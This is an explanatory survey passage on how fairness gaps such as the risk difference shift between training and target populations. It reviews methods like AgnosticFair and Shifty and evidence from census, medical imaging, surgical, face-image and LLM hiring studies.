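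The paper that proposed AgnosticFair used the same two datasets in a federated setting, with the training records divided between two organisations. For Adult, the biased training sample included 80% of people employed by private companies and 20% of everyone else, and the remaining records formed the test set. One organisation held the private employees' training records and the other held everyone else's. For the Dutch data, the training sample included 80% of married people with children and 40% of the others. AgnosticFair applies weights to both the mistakes and the fairness limit. Each person's weight is a sum of 200 bell-shaped curves centred on training records, so similar people get similar weights. Training again uses the weights that make the loss highest.

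| Test RD | Adult, random split | Adult, biased split | Dutch, random split | Dutch, biased split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.1490 | 0.1477 | 0.1698 | 0.1945 |
| Ordinary limit | 0.0235 | 0.0852 | 0.0325 | 0.0961 |
| AgnosticFair | 0.0299 | 0.0196 | 0.0270 | 0.0371 |

On Adult, the biased split hardly changed the unconstrained classifier's gap but more than tripled the constrained classifier's. So a developer cannot judge how well a limit on the gap will hold on shifted data by checking how stable the unconstrained classifier's gap is. The shift upsets the balance between different kinds of people that keeps the constrained classifier's gap small, and the unconstrained classifier does not rely on such a balance.

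The ordinary limit worked well on the random splits, so overfitting was a minor problem on these datasets compared with the shift. Du and colleagues state that the constrained classifier was also fair on the biased training data. They plot this for Adult, but their tables list only test gaps.

When training weighted the mistakes but not the limit on the gap, the test gap was 0.0450 among private employees, who dominated the training data, but the limit failed among everyone else, where the gap was 0.0795. The pooled gap was 0.0673. AgnosticFair reduced these gaps to 0.0208, 0.0177 and 0.0196 respectively, while accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%.

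These results are also averages of 20 runs, reported without a measure of spread. The text and tables disagree on one figure, the accuracy on Adult of a version with no limit on the gap, which is 0.8264 in the text and 0.8294 in the table. The table is probably right, because its figure matches the improvement of 0.0296 reported in the text.

### Compared with predicting a low income for everyone

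A constant classifier, which always has an RD of zero, can also be fairly accurate. About 24.8% of the 45,222 people in Adult have a high income, so predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75.2% of the time. (The rates mentioned in the first section, 30% for men and 11% for women, give nearly the same figure if a third of the people are women.)

| Adult, Du and Wu's experiment | Test RD | Test accuracy | Points above 75.2% |
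|---|---|---|---|
| Low income for everyone | 0 | 0.752 | 0 |
| No limit, random training sample | 0.137 | 0.813 | 6.0 |
| No limit, biased sample | 0.123 | 0.788 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary limit, biased sample | 0.096 | 0.762 | 1.0 |
| Weighted limit, with unlabelled test records | 0.042 | 0.782 | 2.9 |
| Weighted limit, without test records | 0.024 | 0.768 | 1.6 |

The method with the smallest test gap made about 160 more correct predictions than the constant classifier, out of 10,222. The advantage may be smaller, because another table in the same paper gives the method's accuracy at the same setting as 0.7628 instead of 0.7678, which would reduce it to about 110. With a narrower range of weights, the test gap was 0.0114, but accuracy was 0.7558, or about 40 more correct predictions than the constant classifier.

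A tougher benchmark is to take a classifier trained with no limit on its RD and change each positive prediction to a negative one with a fixed probability, regardless of who the person is. If a share q of the positive predictions remain, the RD shrinks to q times its original size. As q falls, accuracy moves linearly towards 75.2%. *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) plots a baseline of this kind beside its results.

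Du and Wu did not include a lottery, but its results can be calculated from their figures. Their most accurate classifier trained on the biased sample was an existing method that weights mistakes and ignores the gap. It had an accuracy of 0.8048 and an RD of 0.1333. Keeping a random 31% of its positive predictions would give an RD of 0.042 and an accuracy of about 0.769. The weighted limit with unlabelled test records achieved 0.782 at the same gap, a modest improvement. Keeping 18% would give an RD of 0.024 and an accuracy of about 0.762. The version without test records is 0.6 points more accurate than that, or 0.1 points if the lower accuracy figure is correct. Its small gap may therefore come mostly from making fewer positive predictions, but Du and Wu do not report the selection rates needed to check this.

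Du and Wu note that their methods were more accurate on test data than in training, and they present this as an advantage of robust learning. The constant classifier, which predicts a low income for everyone, would probably also be more accurate on the test data, because the training sample has too many well-educated people, who more often have high incomes.

On the random split of Adult, the constant classifier had an accuracy of 75.2%. AgnosticFair exceeded that by 2.3 points, at 77.5%, and the classifier with no limit exceeded it by 6.1 points. The 75.2% benchmark does not apply to the biased split, where people outside private companies are over-represented and the share of high incomes may be different.

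### What later methods assume

A weighted limit needs some information about the target population, or an assumption in its place. Later methods differ mainly in what they require. Giguere and colleagues ask the user to describe the shift. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues) uses unlabelled records from the target population. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn require neither a description of the shift nor target records. The same is true of *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023).

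| | Information about the target | Shift it is meant to handle | Gap it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giguere and colleagues | New shares of one attribute, or a range for them | Only those shares change | Chosen by the user, including the RD |
| An and colleagues | Features and groups, without outcomes | Features change but the correct answer for each person stays the same | Equalized odds gap |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Shifts equivalent to a small change in the model's parameters | RD |
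| Baharlouei and Razaviyayn | None | Any | RD or equalized odds, including the true positive rate alone |

Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues, trains a candidate classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap under the worst demographic shares the user considers possible. If the bound exceeds the user's limit, Shifty returns "no solution found" instead of a classifier. The classifier in the previous section had an RD between men and women of 0.02 when an ethnic minority made up 10% of each sex, and 0.10 when it made up half. If the user allows for a minority share of up to 50% and sets a limit of 0.05, Shifty should reject this classifier, provided it has enough data to measure the rates well.

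Education could be the attribute whose shares change. Du and Wu sampled at random within each level of education, so their shift on Adult satisfies Shifty's assumption exactly if the user names education. The guarantee does not cover a change in an attribute the user did not name.

Giguere and colleagues also tested Du and Wu's method as a competitor to Shifty. On data from 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, they set a limit of 0.10 on the RD between women and men. After training, they changed the racial mix of the population, raising one category from 0.6% to 30%. Across several fairness measures on these data, including the RD, Du and Wu's method often slightly exceeded the target failure rate of 5%. On Adult, with limits on error rates, it frequently produced unfair models. Shifty kept its failure rate within 5% in all of these experiments where the user knew the new population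 shares, but it often returned no solution when the limits on error rates were strict.

This retest is informative but not quite an even comparison, because the researchers built the shifts to satisfy Shifty's assumptions. They acknowledge that Du and Wu designed their method for a different kind of shift. Shifty also counts "no solution found" as fair, so its failure rate needs to be read alongside how often it returns a classifier.

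Jiang and colleagues start from a simple inequality:

target gap ≤ source gap + change in group A's average prediction + change in group B's average prediction.

To keep the last two terms small without target data, they penalise classifiers whose average prediction for either group would rise sharply after a small change in the model's parameters. They justify this with a theorem that, for any shift, some change in the parameters has the same effect on the average loss. That change may be larger than the ones the penalty covers, and it can affect the gap differently from the shift. The inequality can also overstate how much the gap will grow. If both groups' averages fall by 0.10, the gap stays the same, but the inequality allows it to grow by 0.20.

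The method was tested on the Adult dataset, with training data sampled from a shifted part of the feature distribution at three strengths of shift. The results include the spread over five runs, which makes them easier to judge than Du and Wu's.

| Test RD, Adult | Mild shift | Medium shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.1511 ± 0.0004 | 0.1516 ± 0.0009 | 0.1523 ± 0.0014 |
| Ordinary penalty on the gap | 0.0379 ± 0.0006 | 0.0374 ± 0.0011 | 0.0372 ± 0.0005 |
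| Adversarial training | 0.0083 ± 0.0026 | 0.0107 ± 0.0087 | 0.0128 ± 0.0074 |
| Fair consistency regularization | 0.0998 ± 0.0006 | 0.1001 ± 0.0007 | 0.1000 ± 0.0005 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.0044 ± 0.0005 | 0.0046 ± 0.0010 | 0.0175 ± 0.0015 |

Weight perturbation is Jiang and colleagues' own method. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's output, and the classifier learns to make this difficult. Under the strong shift, adversarial training had a smaller average gap than weight perturbation but was less accurate (79.0% against 80.2%). Jiang and colleagues attribute their method's decline to an approximation that works only for mild shifts.

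The first two rows of the table raise doubts about the test. The gap under the ordinary penalty stayed at about 0.037 as the shift grew, so this kind of sampling barely affected it. Selecting people by education or employer, as in the earlier experiments, harmed a constrained classifier much more. A method can therefore do well on this test without solving the problem that Du and Wu found.

Classifiers were also trained on census records from Michigan and tested on records from California, where they predicted who had a high income. The risk difference was 0.029 with the ordinary penalty, 0.014 with weight perturbation and 0.010 with adversarial training. Accuracy was 74.6% with weight perturbation and 73.4% with adversarial training.

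Fair consistency regularization, the method of An and colleagues, did poorly in the table above. It starts from a model's own predictions for unlabelled target records and trains the model to keep those predictions the same when a record changes in ways that should not matter. It gives more weight to groups whose predictions are less consistent. For photographs of faces, such changes might be a different angle or expression. For census records, it is less obvious which changes should leave a prediction of income the same, which may explain the weak results on Adult.

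The method also aims for equalized odds, not a small RD, but its gap in true positive rates on Adult was about 0.095, which is smaller than the 0.143 with no penalty but larger than the 0.033 with the ordinary penalty. An and colleagues' guarantee requires a starting model that is reasonably accurate and fair in both populations. They acknowledge that no such model is available in practice, so their algorithm starts with an imperfect one and updates it repeatedly.

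To account for constant classifiers, their paper reports the variance in accuracy across the four combinations of group and outcome, as well as the equalized odds gap. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone has no equalized odds gap, but it is right about everyone with a low income and wrong about everyone with a high one, so the variance of the four accuracies is 0.25, the largest value possible.

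Baharlouei and Razaviyayn make the broadest claim. They state that for any shift, and for any limit above zero, some setting of their method keeps the RD in the target within the limit. The method penalises the statistical dependence between decisions and groups, allowing for a margin ε around the dependence measured in training. In one version the penalty simplifies to

D + 2ε√D + ε²,

where D is the dependence in the training data. The penalty is lowest when D is zero, whatever the target looks like. The classifier in the example of 2,000 men and women has selection rates of 0.37 for both sexes in the sample, so D is zero and no choice of ε would penalise it further. Its RD in the population is still 0.08.

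The published proof goes wrong here. It compares the trained model with one that decides at random and treats the random model's penalty as zero, but by the formula above it is ε². Making ε large enough to cover a big shift also makes this penalty large, so the claimed limit no longer follows. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn acknowledge a different weakness, that the theorem does not guarantee anything about accuracy.

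One of their experiments is still useful because it holds the training gap constant. They trained ten classifiers on income data from California, with four groups defined by race and sex, and set the training gap in true positive rates to 0.02 for each. Across the 50 states, the average test gap ranged from 0.035 to 0.135. A version of their own method had the smallest average test gap, 0.035, with an average accuracy of 69.7%. An earlier method with a plain penalty on D had a gap of 0.051 and an accuracy of 70.2%. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because the new penalty depends only on D and a stronger plain penalty should be able to produce much the same classifiers. These results concern true positive rates and may not hold for the RD.

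### When a limit on the gap improves accuracy

In Du and Wu's experiment, the ordinary limit failed to control the gap and also lowered accuracy on the test data. But a limit can also raise test accuracy when the training sample under-represents a group. A classifier trained on such a sample may fit that group poorly because errors on it add little to the total training error, and a limit can force the classifier to make more accurate predictions for that group.

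Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, worked out when this helps. Their simplest case requires equal error rates in two groups and assumes that only the group shares differ between source and target. Suppose an unconstrained classifier makes errors on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while a constrained one makes errors on 18% of each. The constrained classifier is more accurate overall if the majority's share of the target is below

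(0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60.

In a training sample that is 90% majority, the limit raises the error rate from 12% to 18%. In a target with groups of equal size, it lowers the error rate from 20% to 18%. A developer who compares error rates on data resembling the training sample would choose the classifier without the limit, which makes more errors on this target.

Maity and colleagues also identified conditions under which training with a fairness constraint recovers the best possible classifier for the target. For example, requiring equalized odds can do this even when the sample's group shares within each outcome are badly wrong. The best classifier must already satisfy equalized odds, the sample must have the right overall share of each outcome, and people with a given outcome and group must have the same distribution of features in the sample and the target.

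One experiment used COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, with four groups defined by sex and race. Classifiers were trained under either a loose or a tight limit on the equalized odds gap, then tested on a target in which the four groups were equally common. Over 100 random splits, average accuracy on the target was 65.2% under the tight limit, with a spread of 1.3 points, and 63.4% under the loose limit, with a spread of 1.1 points. On test data with the original group shares, the loose limit gave higher accuracy, at 66.8% compared with 66.0% under the tight limit. The same pattern appeared on the Adult dataset.

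The conditions are harder to meet for a limit on the risk difference (RD). Even a perfect classifier has a nonzero RD when base rates differ, so forcing the RD to zero rules out the most accurate classifier for such a target, however well the developer corrects the sample. The limit could still improve on a classifier that neglects a group.

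## How far does the gap move between real places, years and settings?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which people to over-represent. Real populations change in ways nobody chose, often several at once. Tests on such data give a better idea of how far a gap moves in practice, but many compare error rates instead of selection rates. The face and hiring studies below measure the RD, as do most of the census studies, but the medical studies do not.

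### From one US state to another

By 2021 more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the Adult dataset. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to a 1994 census survey and found that its $50,000 income cut-off makes it unusual. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than that in 1994. A standard logistic regression model classifies 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of everyone, largely because low incomes are common in those two groups. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000, the accuracy and the RD of an ordinary classifier both changed substantially. Equalising the selection rates also reduced accuracy more at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000.

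They then built larger datasets from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. A positive prediction means an income above $50,000, and the RD is the selection rate of White people minus that of Black people. In the 2018 income data, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right 63.1% of the time.

For the main test, Ding and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on one state and tested them there and in the 49 others. Accuracy and the RD could each rise or fall when the model was applied to another state. The researchers repeated the test with a separate threshold for each racial group, chosen to equalise selection rates in the training state. With those thresholds, selection rates could still differ between groups in other states.

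Some of this variation must be chance, because several states have very few Black residents. The 2019 income data include only 20 Black people in Montana. If a classifier selects a quarter of them, the 95% margin on that rate alone is about ±19 percentage points. The same data include about 8,500 Black people in California, so the margin there is about ±1 point. A five-point change between California and Montana could therefore easily be sampling error, although a change of that size between California and New York would be real.

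A developer can avoid moving a classifier between states by training a separate one in each. Ding and colleagues compared this with training a single national classifier, and calculated accuracy and RD for the whole country in both cases. They also tried two adjustments, one that transforms the data before training to hide group membership while keeping other information, and one that uses separate thresholds.

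| | One national classifier: accuracy | RD | One classifier per state: accuracy | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 0.177 | 82.8% | 0.169 |
| Transformed data | 78.7% | 0.166 | 79.4% | 0.140 |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.003 | 80.2% | −0.006 |

The margins are about 0.1 percentage points for accuracy and 0.002 to 0.003 for the RD. Training by state raised accuracy by about one point in every row. The RD depended far more on the choice of adjustment than on whether training was national or by state. The small negative gap in the last cell illustrates that a pooled gap can remain even when every state has parity.

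The adjustments' effects also varied by state. Transforming the data reduced the RD by ten percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others. A result from one state is therefore weak evidence about what the same method would do in another.

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used the 2019 data to study error rates instead. They reported differences in false positive and false negative rates between White and Black people, and between White people and a combined "other" group, but no accuracy figures. They trained a simple regression classifier on each state and on Puerto Rico, and tested each one on all the other places. A national classifier, trained without the state used for testing, had smaller and less variable gaps than most of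 the local ones. California's classifier was among the best local ones, with median gaps between White and Black people in other places of 0.081 in the false positive rate and 0.128 in the false negative rate.

Puerto Rico's classifier also had small gaps in the false negative rate. Only 12% of the people in its training data earned more than $50,000, and it predicted low incomes for almost all high earners elsewhere. The groups therefore had similar error rates, but the rates were high for all of them.

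Ghodsi and colleagues then added two adjustments, one that reweights the training records and one that penalises dependence on race. Both kinds of classifier became fairer, and the national one still did better. Its gap in false negative rates between White and Black people remained unusually large in six states, including Montana and South Dakota. These rates are calculated only from people with high incomes, so the Montana gap may depend on very few Black residents. The large gaps in Missouri and Arkansas are harder to attribute to small samples, since the data include about 2,200 and 1,500 Black people there, respectively.

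The paper also proposes that a classifier's gaps will be smaller in places whose average features resemble those of the training data. The figures in its summary table do not fit this well. The combined gap in the two error rates is 0.35 for North Carolina (the state most similar to the others), 0.17 for Idaho (in the middle) and 0.30 for Massachusetts (the least similar). Three states are too few to settle the matter, but there is reason to expect a loose relationship, because the gap depends on how differently the two groups' features change, which an overall measure of similarity can miss.

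### From one year to the next

Gaps moved much less over time. Ding and colleagues trained national income classifiers on data from 2014 and tested them on each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the RD stayed essentially constant. The same was true after each of three adjustments, so a classifier with equal selection rates in 2014 still had them in 2018. The RD was also stable when classifiers predicted public health insurance, employment, a recent change of address or a long commute, although accuracy fell on most of these tasks.

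An analysis by Chen and colleagues helps explain the difference between place and time. They used the same survey, with men and women as the groups, and scored how strongly each variable had shifted. Between states, the scores for type of employer, working hours, sex and race were at least 200 times the score for income, the label. Between 2014 and 2018 within a state, the score was about 0.1 for income and less than 0.01 for every feature. They conclude that changes between states are close to covariate shift and changes over time are close to label shift.

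The changes over time may fit concept shift better, because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 while wages rose. Suppose a nurse earned $48,000 in 2014, and another nurse of the same age, education and hours earned $52,000 in 2018. The classifier receives the same features and makes the same prediction for both, but the correct answer has changed. This kind of shift can lower accuracy but leaves the RD unchanged, which matches what Ding and colleagues found. The stable RD would then follow from how the measure works, and would not show that the classifier's predictions still suited each group equally well.

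The national figures can also hide changes within states. When Chen and colleagues reused state classifiers from 2014 on 2018 data, they found that the gap between women and men could grow while accuracy fell. They present this as an example of the harm a shift can do, so it may not be typical. Changes in small states are uncertain. The 2019 data include 3,154 people from Wyoming. If half of them are women, and the selection rates are about 0.45 for men and 0.25 for women, the margin of error on a change in the gap between two years is almost ±0.05.

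Ding and colleagues trained one classifier on data from 1994 and another on data from 2018. The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 0.115 in 1994 (0.580 and 0.465) and 0.148 in 2018 (0.665 and 0.517), while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.8%. They use these results to argue that neither more data nor the passage of time removes a disparity by itself. The figures do not show how one classifier's gap changes over time, because the model was retrained. The task also changed, since 24% of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994 and about 37% did in 2018.

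### Ten years of surgical patients

Four years of steady economic growth are a mild test of how far the gap moves. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows three medical models for a decade. The models are random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Davis and colleagues trained them on operations performed at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities in 2013 and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covers 1,739,666 surgical cases, including 172,345 from 2013.

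A positive prediction here is a warning of a complication, so it is not clearly a favourable decision. The study reports gaps in accuracy, sensitivity (the true positive rate), specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and calibration (how well predicted risks match actual ones). The next table gives the initial gaps between women and men on 2013 test data, with 95% intervals for sensitivity.

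| Women minus men, 2013 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Specificity gap | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 77.6% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.086 (−0.225 to 0.215) |
| Readmission | 68.0% | 0.096 | 0.114 | −0.138 (−0.222 to −0.073) |
| Pneumonia | 80.8% | 0.090 | 0.093 | −0.179 (−0.344 to −0.014) |

Accuracy and specificity are almost the same measure when an outcome is rare. Only about 1% of patients died, so the mortality model's accuracy depends almost entirely on how often it gives false warnings about survivors. Its higher accuracy for women means fewer false warnings about them. Davis and colleagues do not report the RD in warnings, but the specificity gap gives a good estimate of it. With so few deaths, nearly all warnings are false, so the share of women the model flagged must have been roughly 12 percentage points lower than the share of men.

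Between 2014 and 2023, accuracy and specificity fell for both sexes in all three original models, and the gaps between women and men widened. By the same reasoning, the RD in warnings for death and pneumonia must have widened too. This differs from the census results, perhaps because the patients' features changed. The share of patients with renal failure rose from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% over the following decade, and the share with complicated hypertension from 5.9% to 10.5%. A model that treats such diagnoses as risk factors will flag more people as the diagnoses become more common. If the diagnoses increased more among men, who were over 90% of patients, the gap between men and women would grow.

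Race made less difference at the start. The accuracy gaps between Black and White patients were 0.020 for death, −0.005 for readmission and 0.013 for pneumonia. The readmission model's gaps by race then stayed stable, even though its overall accuracy fell. The pneumonia model was initially more accurate for Black patients, but its accuracy fell faster for them and the gap grew, so the gap must have passed through zero and changed direction.

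The calibration gap sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the accuracy gap. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women but got worse for men, which narrowed the calibration gap even as the accuracy gap widened.

Davis and colleagues also tested whether routine maintenance would limit the gaps. An automatic monitor tracked each model's calibration across all patients and adjusted the predicted risks when calibration worsened. It adjusted the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

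| Original model's gap | Change without updates | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Slowed the widening |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned the gap to near its initial size |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No clear effect |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Improved accuracy for both groups but left the gap |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Kept the gap stable, so it was wider than without updates |

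These mixed effects are unsurprising, because each update applied the same correction to everyone's predicted risk, and such a correction mostly suits the largest group. Men accounted for 1,580,989 cases and women for 158,677, and the updates improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men. It is unclear whether the updates also limited the growth in that model's accuracy gap by sex. According to the paper's discussion section, they partly did, but its results section reports no effect, with p-values of 0.73 to 0.75.

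Even this study has too few women for some measures. It includes about 3,700 operations on women in an average quarter, and fewer than 40 of them would have died within 30 days. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the margin of error for a single quarter is about ±0.13. The evidence for the trends in specificity is much stronger because it comes from thousands of women who survived. Davis and colleagues did not correct for testing many measures, but they used a significance threshold of 1% instead of 5% and described the work as exploratory.

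### The same X-ray model at another hospital

The veterans' data come from one health system. Moving a model to another hospital can change the patients, the equipment and the frequency of each disease all at once, as in Schrouff and colleagues' comparison of skin patients in two countries. When these change together, even the equalized odds gap can change.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that both the images and the frequency of disease differed significantly across six collections of chest X-rays for most demographic groups. For example, a collapsed lung appeared in 0.3% of the images from Alicante and in 28.4% of one collection from Bethesda.

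The researchers trained 3,456 models on 357,167 X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the group attribute, the training method and the settings. They measured the gap in false negative rates for models that detect a disease and in false positive rates for models that classify X-rays as healthy, because both errors miss a disease and delay treatment.

Standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. When models looked for an enlarged heart, the false negative rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by 20 points. Methods that removed information about age, or that trained for the worst-off group, closed this gap in Boston while keeping a similar area under the ROC curve. But among models that predict whether an X-ray is healthy, those with smaller gaps in false positive rates tended to have larger calibration gaps and lower precision.

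Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. They calculated the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and group attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so the ranking of models barely changed. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another 3. Overall performance carried over well in every case.

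A hospital that chose its model by the gap in Boston would therefore have done well in about half of these cases. In five cases, that choice would have tended to widen the gap at the new site. Yang and colleagues found that the amount of demographic information in a model's internal features was a better guide. Models with less of it often had smaller gaps at new sites.

These correlations describe the ranking of models by gap, not the size of the gaps. Every model's gap could shrink at a new hospital even if the correlation were negative, or grow even if it were 0.98. Only two of the six collections, Boston and Stanford, record race, so any test of whether a racial gap carries over from Boston depends on Stanford alone.

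### From photographs to sketches

Image datasets can include larger changes in appearance than hospitals usually encounter. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, paintings and other art, cartoons, and sketches. In its fairness tests, a classifier predicts whether a face belongs to an older person. The RD is the difference in how often the classifier predicts "older" for men and women, or for Black people and everyone else.

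They tested classifiers both on random splits of each dataset and on a kind of image missing from the training data. For comparison, they included two existing datasets, FairFace and UTK-FairFace. The held-out images showed people of one racial category in FairFace and came from a different source in UTK-FairFace. All the methods they tried were designed to reduce gaps or to keep them small in new domains. The next table gives the median result across five methods for the random splits and six for the held-out images.

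| | Random split: accuracy | RD | Held-out images: accuracy | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face4FairShifts, by sex | 75.9% | 0.083 | 80.2% | 0.138 |
| Face4FairShifts, by race | 74.7% | 0.150 | 73.1% | 0.166 |
| FairFace, by sex | 87.3% | 0.026 | 89.4% | 0.109 |
| UTK-FairFace, by sex | 83.9% | 0.019 | 86.2% | 0.091 |
| UTK-FairFace, by race | 84.7% | 0.095 | 78.4% | 0.143 |

The median RD is larger on held-out images in all five rows, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The shift cannot explain the whole increase, because the two halves of the table use different methods. Accuracy rises in the three comparisons by sex, which a harder test would not normally cause, so the methods in the second half were probably more accurate to begin with.

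The two halves also calculate the RD differently. A random split gives one gap for all the images together, while the held-out tests average the absolute gaps of the separate domains. If photographs and cartoons have opposite gaps, these could cancel in the first figure, like those of the two bank branches earlier, but both would count in the second. The held-out figure could therefore be larger even for the same classifier on the same images. To isolate the effect of the shift, Lin and colleagues would need to test the same method on each style twice, once with that style in the training data and once without.

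### The same résumé in a more realistic prompt

A language model that screens job applicants can also be treated as a classifier, with "interview" as the favourable decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models real résumés from information technology workers, in versions that differed only in the name and other signs of race and sex. Each résumé appeared in every version, so the groups had identical qualifications and any systematic gap came from those signs. They then varied the prompt around the résumé, which is in effect part of the decision rule, while keeping the applicants the same.

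With simple prompts that described the task and told the model not to discriminate, the RD between Black and White applicants was below 0.02 for all four open models. The more realistic prompts kept the same instructions and added a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With these prompts, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 0.02 to 0.11 in favour of Black applicants. Across all models and settings, the largest gap was 0.12 when averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions and 0.15 with a single instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the company text made little difference.

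Small changes to the prompt could remove the gap or bring it back. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 0.06 to 0.09 when the prompt described Meta and asked for only a yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates restored it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, which makes the comparison inexact for Claude.

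Acceptance rates also affect the comparison between simple and realistic prompts. With simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which limited how large the gap could be. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95.2%, so with groups of equal size its RD could not have exceeded 0.096. Mistral accepted 86.9% with simple prompts and 39.7% in the realistic setting. Its plain RD grew more than fivefold between the two, but the normalised difference from the first section, which adjusts for the acceptance rate, less than doubled, from about 0.08 to 0.14.

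The gap was visible only in the models' selection rates, not in their explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and neither appeared in its reasoning for any of them.

They also tested a remedy that changes the open models' internal activations. It finds the directions that distinguish the groups and moves every applicant's activations to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. The gaps usually fell below 0.01 and never exceeded 0.025. They could not measure accuracy in hiring because there is no correct answer about whom to interview. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, the models' accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

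The remedy may have affected more than the treatment of race and sex. It raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising one group's rate to match the other's increases the average by only half the gap, so even a gap of 0.12 would account for only 6 of the 13.5 percentage points. The tests cover one occupation and models from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size for other jobs or current models.

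### Does the gap usually grow?

How far the gap moves depends partly on where it starts. A classifier adjusted to parity has an absolute RD of zero, so any change widens the gap. If an unadjusted classifier has an RD of 0.177, its gap can grow or shrink, and Ding and colleagues saw both when they moved classifiers between states. A count of how often gaps grew would therefore depend heavily on how many classifiers had been adjusted beforehand.

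The size of the change also varies widely. The national income classifiers' RD hardly moved in four years, while a longer prompt moved Mistral's by nine percentage points with the same applicants. Changes of place or setting generally had larger effects than a few years in the same place, perhaps because they alter the features more. But time alone can also cause a large change when the features keep changing for a decade, as they did for the surgical models.

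Changes in accuracy were a poor guide to changes in the gap. Accuracy fell in the census data without a change in the RD, and it fell for readmissions without a change in the gaps by race. Updates to the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them. An institution that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a change in the gap, or investigate when the gap has not changed.

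## Can the gap on new data be estimated or bounded in advance?

How well a developer can predict the gap in a new population depends on what they know about that population. A developer who has a sample of its members' features and groups can measure the RD directly. One who has a description of how the population differs from the source can estimate it. One who knows only a limit on the size of the shift can calculate an upper bound, which is often far above the true gap.

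### With unlabelled target records

A bank that has a sample of applications from a new region can run its classifier on them and count the approvals in each group, without knowing who would repay. The resulting estimate of the gap has the usual sampling error and is valid for any kind of shift.

Accuracy and the equalized odds gap do require outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate them without target outcomes under label shift within groups. Each group's true and false positive rates stay the same under this shift, so the equalized odds gap measured on source data carries over. Accuracy also depends on the new base rates, which the bank can work out from the selection rates:

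new base rate = (target selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier base-rate example, group B had a true positive rate of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.32, and the classifier selected 62% of the group in the target data. The new base rate is therefore (0.62 − 0.32)/(0.92 − 0.32) = 0.50. The classifier's accuracy on the group is 0.50 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.80, up from 0.75 in the source data.

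This calculation is called black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's decisions. Asiaee and Aryan also tried expectation-maximisation, which uses predicted probabilities. It takes the source base rate as its first estimate, adjusts each person's probability for the current estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. The two methods gave nearly identical results in their experiments.

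Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies sampling error when the classifier separates the outcomes poorly. With 500 target applicants from group B and a TPR − FPR of 0.60, the margin of error is about ±0.04 for the selection rate and ±0.07 for the estimated base rate. If TPR − FPR were 0.20, the margin for the base rate would be about ±0.21. A theorem in the same paper shows a similar problem for an RD calculated from estimated base rates, but that calculation is unnecessary because putting the estimated base rate back into the formula for the selection rate returns the original selection rate.

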